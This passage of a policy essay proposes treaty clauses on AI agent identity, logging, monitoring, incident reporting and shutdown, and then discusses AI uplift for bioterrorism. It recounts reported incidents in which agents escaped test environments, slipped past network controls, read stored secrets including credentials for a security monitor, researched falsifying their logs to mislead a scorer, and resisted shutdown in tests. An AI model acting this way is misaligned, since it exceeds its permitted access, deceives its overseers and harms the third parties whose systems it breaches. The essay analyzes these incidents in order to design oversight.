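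Even investigators with full access can struggle to tell which agent did what. METR's team at first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Part of the trouble inside OpenAI was that many workloads shared one login, so it did not identify the agent behind each action.

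Under an identity duty, the operator would give each run of an agent its own identifier, much like a number plate. The identifier would be signed cryptographically so that others could detect a forgery, and the agent's software would attach it to every request to an outside system. A register would link the identifier to the operator, the model and a responsible person, without publishing the customer's name. The Australian Signals Directorate already recommends that organisations appoint a named executive to answer for the risks of their own use of AI, and that executive could be the responsible person in the register.

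An inspector could test this by taking 100 agent requests from the records of outside websites and asking the operator to trace each one to a run and a person. The inspector would measure how many requests the operator can trace and how long that takes. A company could technically comply by giving all its agents the same identifier, so the article would have to require a separate one for each run. The requirement would not stop criminals, who would leave the identifier off. But if most lawful agents carried one, websites could be more wary of automated visitors that didn't.

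### Records and alarms

A logging duty should require companies to keep a separate record of their agents' actions that the agents cannot reach. It would cover each agent's instructions, each use of a tool, the data that went in and out, and every human approval. This would be the official version of the agent traces that Delangue asked companies to share. Agents in the Hugging Face case researched how to falsify their records because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read those records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record of this kind.

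A year looks like a sensible minimum for operators to keep agents' logs. The EU AI Act requires at least six months for the logs of high-risk systems, but that would have been too short for the Medicare breach. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that after the breach OpenAI began reviewing tests going back to November 2025, about eleven months before the October 2026 hearing. The drawback is that these logs contain customers' private data, and sometimes data that an agent should never have taken.

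An inspector could choose a run from 300 days ago and ask the operator to reconstruct it. If the operator had deposited a short digital fingerprint of each day's records with an outside body, the inspector could compare the records with the fingerprint to check that nobody had edited them since. The easiest way to comply on paper is to store everything in a form that nobody can search. Information Age reports that OpenAI said, the week before the October hearing, that it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to have its models search some 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. Few other operators could afford that, so an unsearchable archive would be almost useless to them.

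Monitoring should make such searches less necessary by catching the behaviour while it happens. AISI's agents acted for up to three days before general security software detected the traffic, and AISI says it had nothing built to monitor the tests as they ran. After the alarm, its staff needed only an hour to respond. In June, an alarm also went off at OpenAI, but staff let the run continue. On 19 July, another OpenAI alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems.

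A monitoring duty therefore needs one time limit for detecting a forbidden action and another for responding to it. OpenAI's new targets could serve as a starting point. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inspector could plant harmless examples of forbidden actions among the agents' work and record how many the monitors catch and how long people take to react. Inspecting documents alone would be much weaker, because an operator can have an excellent monitoring system but set it to raise almost no alerts, or employ someone to close every alert as false.

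OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made when its engineers already knew the details of the incident. Developers also report limits to what they can learn from a model's written reasoning.

### Asking a person first

In the AISI case, a human being did stop the worst act, but he or she was the intended victim. A duty of human approval would put that check on the operator's side. The convention would list certain acts, and the operator's software would hold each one back until a person had agreed to it. The list might include:

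- using a login that the operator did not issue
- contacting strangers or submitting code to a public project
- deleting or overwriting records that belong to someone else
- paying out more than a fixed sum
- changing the agent's own permissions.

Article 14 already has a strict version of this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Requiring two confirmations would be too slow for most of what agents do, but it could suit a few irreversible actions.

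Human approval can easily become a formality. Suppose a clerk handles 400 requests an hour and agrees to all but one in a thousand. At nine seconds each, he has too little time to understand what the agent is about to do. An inspector could collect these figures, and could insert test requests that any attentive person would refuse. Operators might also avoid the duty to seek approval by dividing one large payment into many small ones, or by approving a whole category of acts in advance.

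This duty also depends on the one about permissions, because approval works only if the agent is technically unable to perform the act without it. An agent that gets round a block, as the one at the Medicare portal did, will not stop to ask for approval.

### Can people supervise thousands of agents?

Sceptics can reasonably object that all these measures assume agents work slowly enough for people to keep up. The agents in the Hugging Face case sent nine or ten messages and files a minute, day and night, for five days, and messages were only part of what they did. If 1,200 agents each requested one approval an hour, and each request took two minutes to consider, the operator would need 40 people doing nothing else. METR's investigators had weeks to prepare their report and still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". On this view, a treaty meant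 to ensure human oversight would mostly result in people approving requests without properly considering them.

The reply is that people can supervise a system without following each step. A bank, for example, sets limits on card payments, software checks each payment against them, and staff review only the few that seem wrong. An agent's permissions likewise apply however fast it acts and whether or not anyone is watching, and automated monitors can check far more than people can. OpenAI offers customers a tool in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tested.

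The reply is mostly right, but the same incidents show its limits. OpenAI did restrict its agents' network access, but the agents got past the restrictions through flaws nobody knew about. On 19 July the agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's own security-monitoring tool. A monitor that shares a network with the agents may therefore fail when the operator needs it, and OpenAI concludes that controls must be independent of one another. On 27 June people made the wrong decision even though the automated part worked.

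This suggests that a convention should specify where it requires human attention. People would set the permissions, approve the listed acts and answer the alarms, and software would handle the rest of the oversight. The treaty could also limit how many agents an operator runs, based on how well it supervises them. For example, an operator that catches 95% of planted violations with 100 agents running, but only 60% with 10,000, would have to run fewer until its monitoring improved. If nobody answers a serious alarm in time, the activity should pause automatically, which requires a working way to stop an agent.

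### Telling the affected state

Some agents will cause trouble abroad whatever their operators do, and the affected country's government then needs to know quickly. At present, companies mostly decide for themselves when to tell it. After the wiki case became public, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended AI behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The press reported in September that OpenAI's practice was to publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or within twelve if they needed a minor investigation.

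Australia intends to set a legal deadline for AI companies' safety reports. On 10 November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. One of them is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not decided how long companies will have to report, and those that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

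A national law of this kind cannot oblige another government to pass on what it knows. Older treaties do. The convention on nuclear accidents that states adopted in 1986, after Chernobyl, requires a government to notify affected states "forthwith", without naming a number of hours. An AI convention could be more exact:

> 1. This article applies when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to, alters or disrupts a computer system that another Party's government operates or that is in that Party's territory, or makes a sustained attempt to do so.
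> 2. Each Party shall require every operator in its jurisdiction, including its own agencies, to report the event to its national contact point within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect it.
> 3. That Party shall notify the contact point of each affected Party within a further 24 hours.
> 4. The first notice shall state when the event happened, which system and agent it involved, whether the activity has stopped, and whom to call. Nobody may delay the notice to complete an investigation.
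> 5. Each Party shall staff its contact point at all hours. The contact point shall acknowledge a notice within 6 hours and inform whoever runs the affected system within 24 hours.
> 6. The notifying Party shall send a full report within 60 days and ensure that the operator keeps the relevant logs for two years.

Paragraph 4 is a response to OpenAI's explanation for its delay. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The 60 days in paragraph 6 allow time for a proper inquiry. METR wants such inquiries to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

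Documents the Australian government tabled in parliament make it possible to test the clause almost hour by hour. The dates and times below are in eastern Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The last column assumes that Australia and the United States were both parties to the convention.

| When | What happened | What the clause would have required |
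|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal and nobody notices | Nothing yet, since nobody suspects anything |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | A report to the US contact point by 13 August and notice to Australia by 14 August |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | This notice is 27 days late and goes to the wrong place |
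| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later | An acknowledgement within 6 hours |
| 15 September, 5.26 pm | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate | The contact point would have known from the start |
| 15 September, 6 pm | Services Australia takes the portal offline | No duty to do so, but the agency would have had the warning by 15 August |
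| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | No separate duty; the contact point could have told them in August |

Services Australia took the portal offline about four days after reading the email. At the same pace, a warning on 15 August would have led it to do so around 19 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. The documents also show that OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the call to the prime minister's office, and a rule that bound only companies would not have shortened that gap.

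The 48-hour limit seems achievable. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI had since begun to monitor its models in real time during tests, and had told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. OpenAI also supports mandatory disclosure. The number of notices may be manageable, at least at first. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents. Including "sustained attempts" would increase that number, but without those words the clause would miss most of what AISI's agents did, because their most serious attempts failed.

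An inspector could compare when an event first appears in the operator's internal records with when the operator sent notice of it, and could call the contact points at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to see whether anyone answers. A company that wanted to appear compliant without being so would send a notice too vague to act on, or avoid putting its suspicions in writing.

The clause's main weakness is that the clock starts only when a company notices an incident. The clause saves 27 of the 83 days, but it does nothing about the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a company that never looks for incidents would never have to report any. The drafters could address this by requiring operators to review the logs of every agent with internet access within, say, seven days, and by starting the clock at the end of that week if a competent review would have found the event. Australia would then have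 been due a notice by 28 June, more than ten weeks before the email arrived.

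## Could it guarantee that AI systems can be shut down?

Even if a government learns quickly that an agent is doing damage, someone still has to stop it. When a company hosts the AI system in a data centre, a convention could ensure that somebody can stop it quickly and is legally required to do so. It could not guarantee this for copies that people have downloaded and run themselves, and no shutdown order can undo earlier damage.

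Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that AI companies already have shutdown tools. According to Mint's *Anthropic Co-Founder Backs ‘AI Kill Switch’ Amid Global Slowdown Class*, he thinks the bigger question is whether governments should require them and whether third parties should check that they work.

### Four things to switch off

A shutdown order could mean any of four acts. The speeds below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

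| What stops | Who can do it | How fast | What it costs | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's run | The customer or the operator | Minutes, once someone has identified the run | One unfinished task | Other runs, and anything the agent has already changed or sent |
| A deployed model | The developer, or the company that hosts it | Minutes to hours | The work of every customer who relies on it | Copies on other people's machines |
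| A training run | The developer | Minutes to hours | Delay and idle chips | Finished models, and saved versions of the unfinished one |
| A computing site | The data centre's operator | Minutes to hours | All other work at the site | Copies at other sites |

Ending a run is by far the least disruptive of these, but people can still be slow to do it, as OpenAI's responders were on 19 July.

An executive of the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that companies should be even more precise. A large organisation may run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure, so switching everything off could do more harm than the agent it was meant to stop. The executive recommends that companies know which passwords and network paths each agent can reach, so they can cancel only that agent's access. This is good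 advice for most incidents, but it fails when an agent has obtained passwords nobody knows about, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. The operator then has to end the agent's run.

Closing a whole site is the bluntest option, but it may be the only one left if the developer does not respond or nobody can tell which machines the agent is using.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

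The best evidence on withdrawing a deployed model comes from 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export control order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. Officials were worried about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

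The government decided that foreigners should lose access, but Anthropic's systems could not block them alone, so Americans lost access too. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide, and that an order can only be as selective as the company's systems allow.

It also frightened governments whose countries depend on American AI. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. In a cable dated 16 July, the US State Department told its diplomats to reply that there was "no government 'magic button'", according to *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That is literally true, since the government sent an order and the company carried it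 out, but the effect on a customer in Paris was the same as if the government had such a button.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI itself decided to pause particular kinds of training, but not all of its work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models, Axios reported. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

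The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model. The wording did not cover less capable models or answers given without tools, and it is unclear whether it covered training without tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

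OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The company thus decided both what the pause covered and when it could end. Under a convention, someone outside the company would have to confirm both.

A short pause mostly just delays training, because developers save versions of a model as they train it and can continue from the last one. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, leaving the 10,000 chips from the earlier example idle for two weeks costs about $6.7 million, or less if the developer can use them for something else. Losing ground to a competitor may well cost more, which gives a company one reason to prefer a rule that also binds its rivals.

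### A switch for the buyer

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the customer to have an off switch as well. Her government and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. When asked there, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an off button to cut access to the company's models in an emergency, Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, she said that being able to tell the seller to stop must be a condition of purchase.

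A government can require a kill switch in its contracts without a treaty. In September Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered her state to develop safeguards for buying AI and to consider a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Barbados has much less bargaining power than a large customer, so a convention could help by requiring every seller to offer the switch as a standard term.

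However, the switch would stop only what Barbados had bought. If a customer in another country had rented the agent that attacked the bank, cancelling Barbados's contracts would not stop it. The government would also have to know which of its services depend on the model, including those that use it through another company's software. The switch would not protect buyers if the seller's government cut them off, as happened in June.

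### Who may order what

On 25 September, scientists, lawmakers and campaigners meeting alongside the UN General Assembly called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to El Cronista. The group AI Safety Connect, not the UN, convened the meeting. To act on the call, governments would need to agree on who can order a shutdown, on what evidence and with what time limit.

Two national texts offer some wording. The first is a bipartisan US bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The second is a proposal by the British MP Alex Sobel, the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network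 and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would let ministers shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. A convention could combine parts of both:

> 1. Each Party shall ensure that operators in its jurisdiction, including its own agencies, can end any agent's run, withdraw any model they host from some or all users, and pause any training run. Data centres shall be able to power off one customer's machines and, as a last resort, the whole site.
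> 2. Each Party shall name an authority, on duty at all hours, that may order any of these steps. The authority must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system is causing or about to cause serious harm, or has interfered with monitoring or with an instruction to stop. This applies equally in training, testing and use.
> 3. The authority shall order the narrowest step likely to work. The operator shall end an agent's run within one hour and complete any other step within four.
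> 4. A Party suffering the harm may request an order from any Party where the operator, the developer or the data centre is located. That Party's authority shall act, or refuse with reasons, within two hours.
> 5. The operator may appeal to a court at once but shall comply in the meantime. An order lapses after 72 hours unless the court extends it. The court may award compensation if the authority had no reasonable grounds.
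> 6. Hospitals, emergency services and utilities on a list agreed in advance shall keep access through separate accounts, unless those accounts are the source of the harm. Each shall maintain a way of working without the model.
> 7. Operators shall hold an unannounced drill twice a year in front of an independent evaluator. Once a year, the authority shall also practise handling a request from another Party.

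The trigger in paragraph 2 is broader than the American one in one respect and narrower in another. Under the US bill, the secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. This can be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor or a loss of control also qualifies, even without damage. However, the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the Hugging Face attack might not have activated it, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left, but nobody should have to settle that question during an emergency.

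The bill also defines losing control very broadly, as it covers a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include a shopping agent that adds unwanted items to a basket to get free delivery. The British text sets a higher threshold. Ministers could act before harm occurs, but only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise of a network poses a catastrophic risk.

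National authorities would give the orders under the clause, because they already have legal power over the companies and sites in their territory. An international body would need its own inspectors and courts to do the same. But many countries could not staff a national authority. According to a UN official cited in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. Neighbouring countries may need to share an authority, as small states sometimes do with courts.

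The time limits are there because the US bill only requires a company to comply "as soon as practicable", which would be hard to enforce. AISI's response in July suggests that one hour is realistic for ending runs. Allowing four hours for a model or a training run leaves time to save data and warn customers. The US bill would also require companies to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and a convention should copy this so that investigators can examine them.

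The American and British texts handle appeals differently. A US company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no date on which an order expires. The British amendment would require ministers to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the requirements or award compensation. The clause's 72-hour limit is stricter than either because it would require a government to show its evidence to a judge within three days, whereas the June order left people asking what the evidence was and how anyone could review it.

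The exemption for hospitals also needs preparation. Anthropic had to shut everyone out because it could not tell its users apart, and a developer that cannot tell a hospital's account from a shop's would have the same problem. Paragraph 6 therefore requires the list and the separate accounts in advance. A convention could also add the US bill's approach, under which regulators would consider having companies move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

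The drills come from the British amendment, which calls for regular emergency exercises. An evaluator could pick one agent's run at random, order the company to end it and time the response. Withdrawing a whole model for a drill would cause an outage, so the company could practise withdrawing it from a small group of users who have agreed to take part. The evaluator should then try to reach the model through every route those users have, because a company might block access through its website but forget the connection that other software uses.

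### Acting on a false alarm, or missing a real one

A rough calculation shows why paragraph 3 requires the narrowest step. The smallest company covered by the US bill would earn $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. If its customers lose ten times what they would have paid for the service, withdrawing the model for three days costs about $45 million in total. The calculation also assumes that a missed alarm leads to $100 million in damage, the bill's threshold.

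The withdrawal costs $45 million whether or not the alarm is real, so it is worthwhile only if there is at least a 45% chance that the alarm is real. If half of the damage has happened before the order takes effect, the order can prevent only $50 million of it, and the chance has to be at least 90%. A withdrawal of 18 days, as in June, would cost about $271 million, far more than the damage.

Now suppose the authority can instead end only the suspicious run, and that repeating the task costs $5,000. Ending the run is then worthwhile even if only one alarm in 20,000 is real. OpenAI's staff faced roughly this choice on 27 June, when stopping the run would only have delayed a test.

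These sums include only financial costs. A false alarm could also injure patients if a hospital relies on the model, and a real catastrophe could cost much more than $100 million. If it cost $10 billion, a chance of catastrophe of less than half a percent would justify the three-day withdrawal. The decision would depend heavily on how bad the authority thinks the harm could get, which nobody can measure well during an incident.

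### Late orders, other copies and stolen switches

Many sceptics doubt that a government could act in time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, says it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve cyber intrusions immediately, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The Hugging Face attack supports his view, because OpenAI realised only a week after it ended that its own agents were responsible. Until then, no authority would have known whom to order to act, or what to tell them to do. In the hospital case, the clause might stop the agent within three hours of a request, but the hospital would still have to restore its stock records.

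In fast incidents, then, an operator's duty to pause after an alarm matters more than a government's power to give orders. That power is more useful when harm continues for days, or when the operator refuses to stop because it disagrees about the danger or does not want to lose revenue.

Thierer also fears that a legal requirement would give "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet without trying to do better. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing how long each company took in its drills, so that customers could compare them.

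Copies in other countries are a more serious limitation. In September the British government rejected a proposal in the House of Lords for an emergency shutdown power. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that blocking access to models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". This is a good argument against relying on one country's switch, but also for a treaty under which other countries would have switches too. The treaty would still not reach a country that stayed out or a copy whose location nobody knows.

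The shutdown switch could become a target. A criminal who forged a shutdown order could take a model away from all its users, and an agent that had stolen the right passwords could disable the switch. The US bill limits the danger from forged orders by leaving the company to carry out the shutdown, so officials would have no direct access to its servers. The British amendment would require secure channels for sending directions. A company could also confirm an order by calling the authority on a known number, which would take a few minutes of the hour allowed. Operators would have to keep the switch on a separate system with its own passwords to protect it from agents.

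Governments might also misuse the switch to pressure other countries. The clause offers some protection, since it requires evidence of serious harm or interference and brings in a judge after 72 hours. But the United States could have ignored these requirements in June, because its order relied on export control law. To prevent a repeat, the convention would have to limit how parties use export controls to cut off one another's access to AI, which would be much harder to negotiate than a duty to hold drills.

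Some models have acted against shutdown instructions in tests, so shutdown should not depend on the model's cooperation. An operator can instead end the program that runs the agent, cancel its passwords, disconnect it from the network or cut the power. These methods work only if the agent has not already copied itself elsewhere or gained control of the shutdown controls, so evaluators should check for both during a drill. The agents should also have no warning of the drill, since an agent that recognised a test might behave better than it would in a real emergency.

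## What could it add to the rules against bioterrorism?

International law already bans biological weapons, whatever tools their makers use. A convention that only banned using AI to develop them, as Amodei proposed to the Security Council, would therefore change little. It could do more by requiring governments to regulate the companies whose services a bioterrorist might use, chiefly AI developers and firms that make DNA to order. How much to ask of those companies depends on how much AI helps bioterrorists, and there is less evidence on that than public warnings suggest.

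### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. The best measurement so far comes from a trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

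Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI made no visible difference, but with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

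The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered the beginners or more than doubled their success, but a fivefold increase looks very unlikely. The people with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

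The trial's participants had an advantage over a real plotter, because they received a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a plotter would have to acquire without attracting attention. But they had only 39 four-hour sessions, and a plotter might keep trying for years.

A bigger problem is that most of the trial ran on older systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released several more capable generations, and there appears to be no comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

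### What newer evidence adds

AI helps beginners much more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which people with AI scored about the same as people without it. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that AI currently improves beginners' plans more than their ability to carry them out.

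Few developers had tested this with people. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed seven developers, of which only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, without doing any laboratory work, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic sorts its models by two levels of chemical and biological ability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can help make new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 had several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model below CB-2, and Anthropic says these limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

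In June, Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2, but *Claude Fable 5*, the model's system card, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If so, AI may matter most for people who already have money and training, and a trial with beginners cannot measure that.

These are a company's judgements about its own products, and outsiders can only partly check them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. An outside laboratory could rerun an automated test in days, but to repeat the human evaluations it would have to find and pay comparable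 experts.

Biologists have shown that AI can design viruses. Lewis (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that US researchers used AI in August 2026 to create new viruses that attack bacteria such as E. coli. Lewis calls this a first, although a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute had described similar work in a preprint in September 2025. These viruses do not infect people, and the work needed specialists with a good laboratory. The work is a reason to take AI-assisted design seriously, but it does not show that a small group of amateurs could do the same with a human disease.

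### Gates, Lewis and the historical record

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, whose foundation funds much global health work, said in an interview quoted in *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that AI's ability to help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people "exists today". He dates the change to early 2026. In *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026), he says small groups can now design a new pathogen, which only states could do before.

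The public test results do not support a claim as strong as Gates's. If Anthropic is right that its best models fall short of CB-2, small groups still need rare expertise to make a new biological weapon. Gates could still be right about the direction of the trend, given how hesitant Anthropic was about Mythos 5.

Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use". They are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and he thinks AI changes neither. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo offers some support for his view. The cult had money and trained scientists, but it failed to kill anyone with biological agents in the early 1990s and turned to nerve gas instead.

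However, Lewis overlooks several attacks when he says that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. He leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 and Japan's biological attacks in China during the Second World War. The claim that these weapons are "easy to create" also fits badly with the trial, in which 144 of 153 people could not complete the core tasks with a harmless virus in a laboratory equipped for them. This difficulty makes an attack by amateurs less likely than he implies, though for a different reason from the one he gives. The chance of infecting one's own side deters governments and most armed groups, but not a person who wants to kill indiscriminately and is prepared to die.

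A successful attack seems unlikely in any given year. AI has probably made one somewhat more likely, but nobody can say by how much. That is enough to justify precautions that place little burden on honest scientists, but rules that would slow down a lot of medical research need better evidence.

### How one difficult step protects the others

An attacker has to succeed at every step of a plot, so making one step harder can offset help the attacker gets with another. The percentages below are invented only to show the arithmetic.

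| Step | At the start | AI doubles success in the laboratory | Controls also cut access to materials tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a workable plan | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Obtaining the materials | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Doing the laboratory work | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Using the weapon effectively | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Avoiding early detection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The whole chain | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

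With both changes, an attempt is a fifth as likely to succeed as it was at the start. Even if AI doubled the success rate of three steps (planning, laboratory work and use), the chance of success would be 1 in 5,000 with the controls, compared with 1 in 500 without them.

The number of people who try matters just as much. If AI encouraged ten times as many attempts, the overall danger would be twice its starting level even with the controls in the last column. The steps are also not really independent, since someone skilled enough for the laboratory work is probably better at evading the controls.

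The tenfold cut assumes that every supplier applies the controls. If a fifth of suppliers do not check their customers, a plotter who picks a supplier at random has a 14% chance of obtaining the materials (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%), and one who seeks out a supplier that does not check has a 50% chance, the same as without controls. This is the best argument for a global rule on bioterrorism, since a country's checks on DNA orders do little if a plotter can order the same DNA from abroad.

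### What the law already forbids

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bars the treaty's 189 member states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a pathogen that an AI system designed. The ban depends on purpose because the same work can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon.

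Article IV covers private people by requiring each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" such weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. "Prevent" could require a lot, but the text does not specify what states must do, and each government decides for itself.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, targets terrorists more directly than the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does. It binds every UN member, including states such as Israel and Egypt that are not parties to the convention. Governments must have effective laws against any non-state actor who tries to make, acquire or use a biological weapon, or who helps or finances such an attempt. They must also control "related materials", which the resolution defines to include technology that could be used to design such a weapon, if a treaty or national control list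 covers it. A government could therefore already restrict certain AI models under the resolution by adding them to its control list, but the resolution doesn't require it to.

A man in one country who is planning an attack could get advice from a language model whose developer is in a second country and order DNA from a company in a third. The first country must have a law under which it can prosecute him. The second has no clear international duty to make the developer test the model or have it refuse his questions, and the third has none to make the DNA company ask who he is. All three governments could claim, with some justification, to have complied with both the convention and the resolution.

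Closing this gap would still leave other biological dangers. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen the convention must cover the full range of threats, including attacks on agriculture and materiel and threats that AI makes possible.

### Fifty years without inspectors

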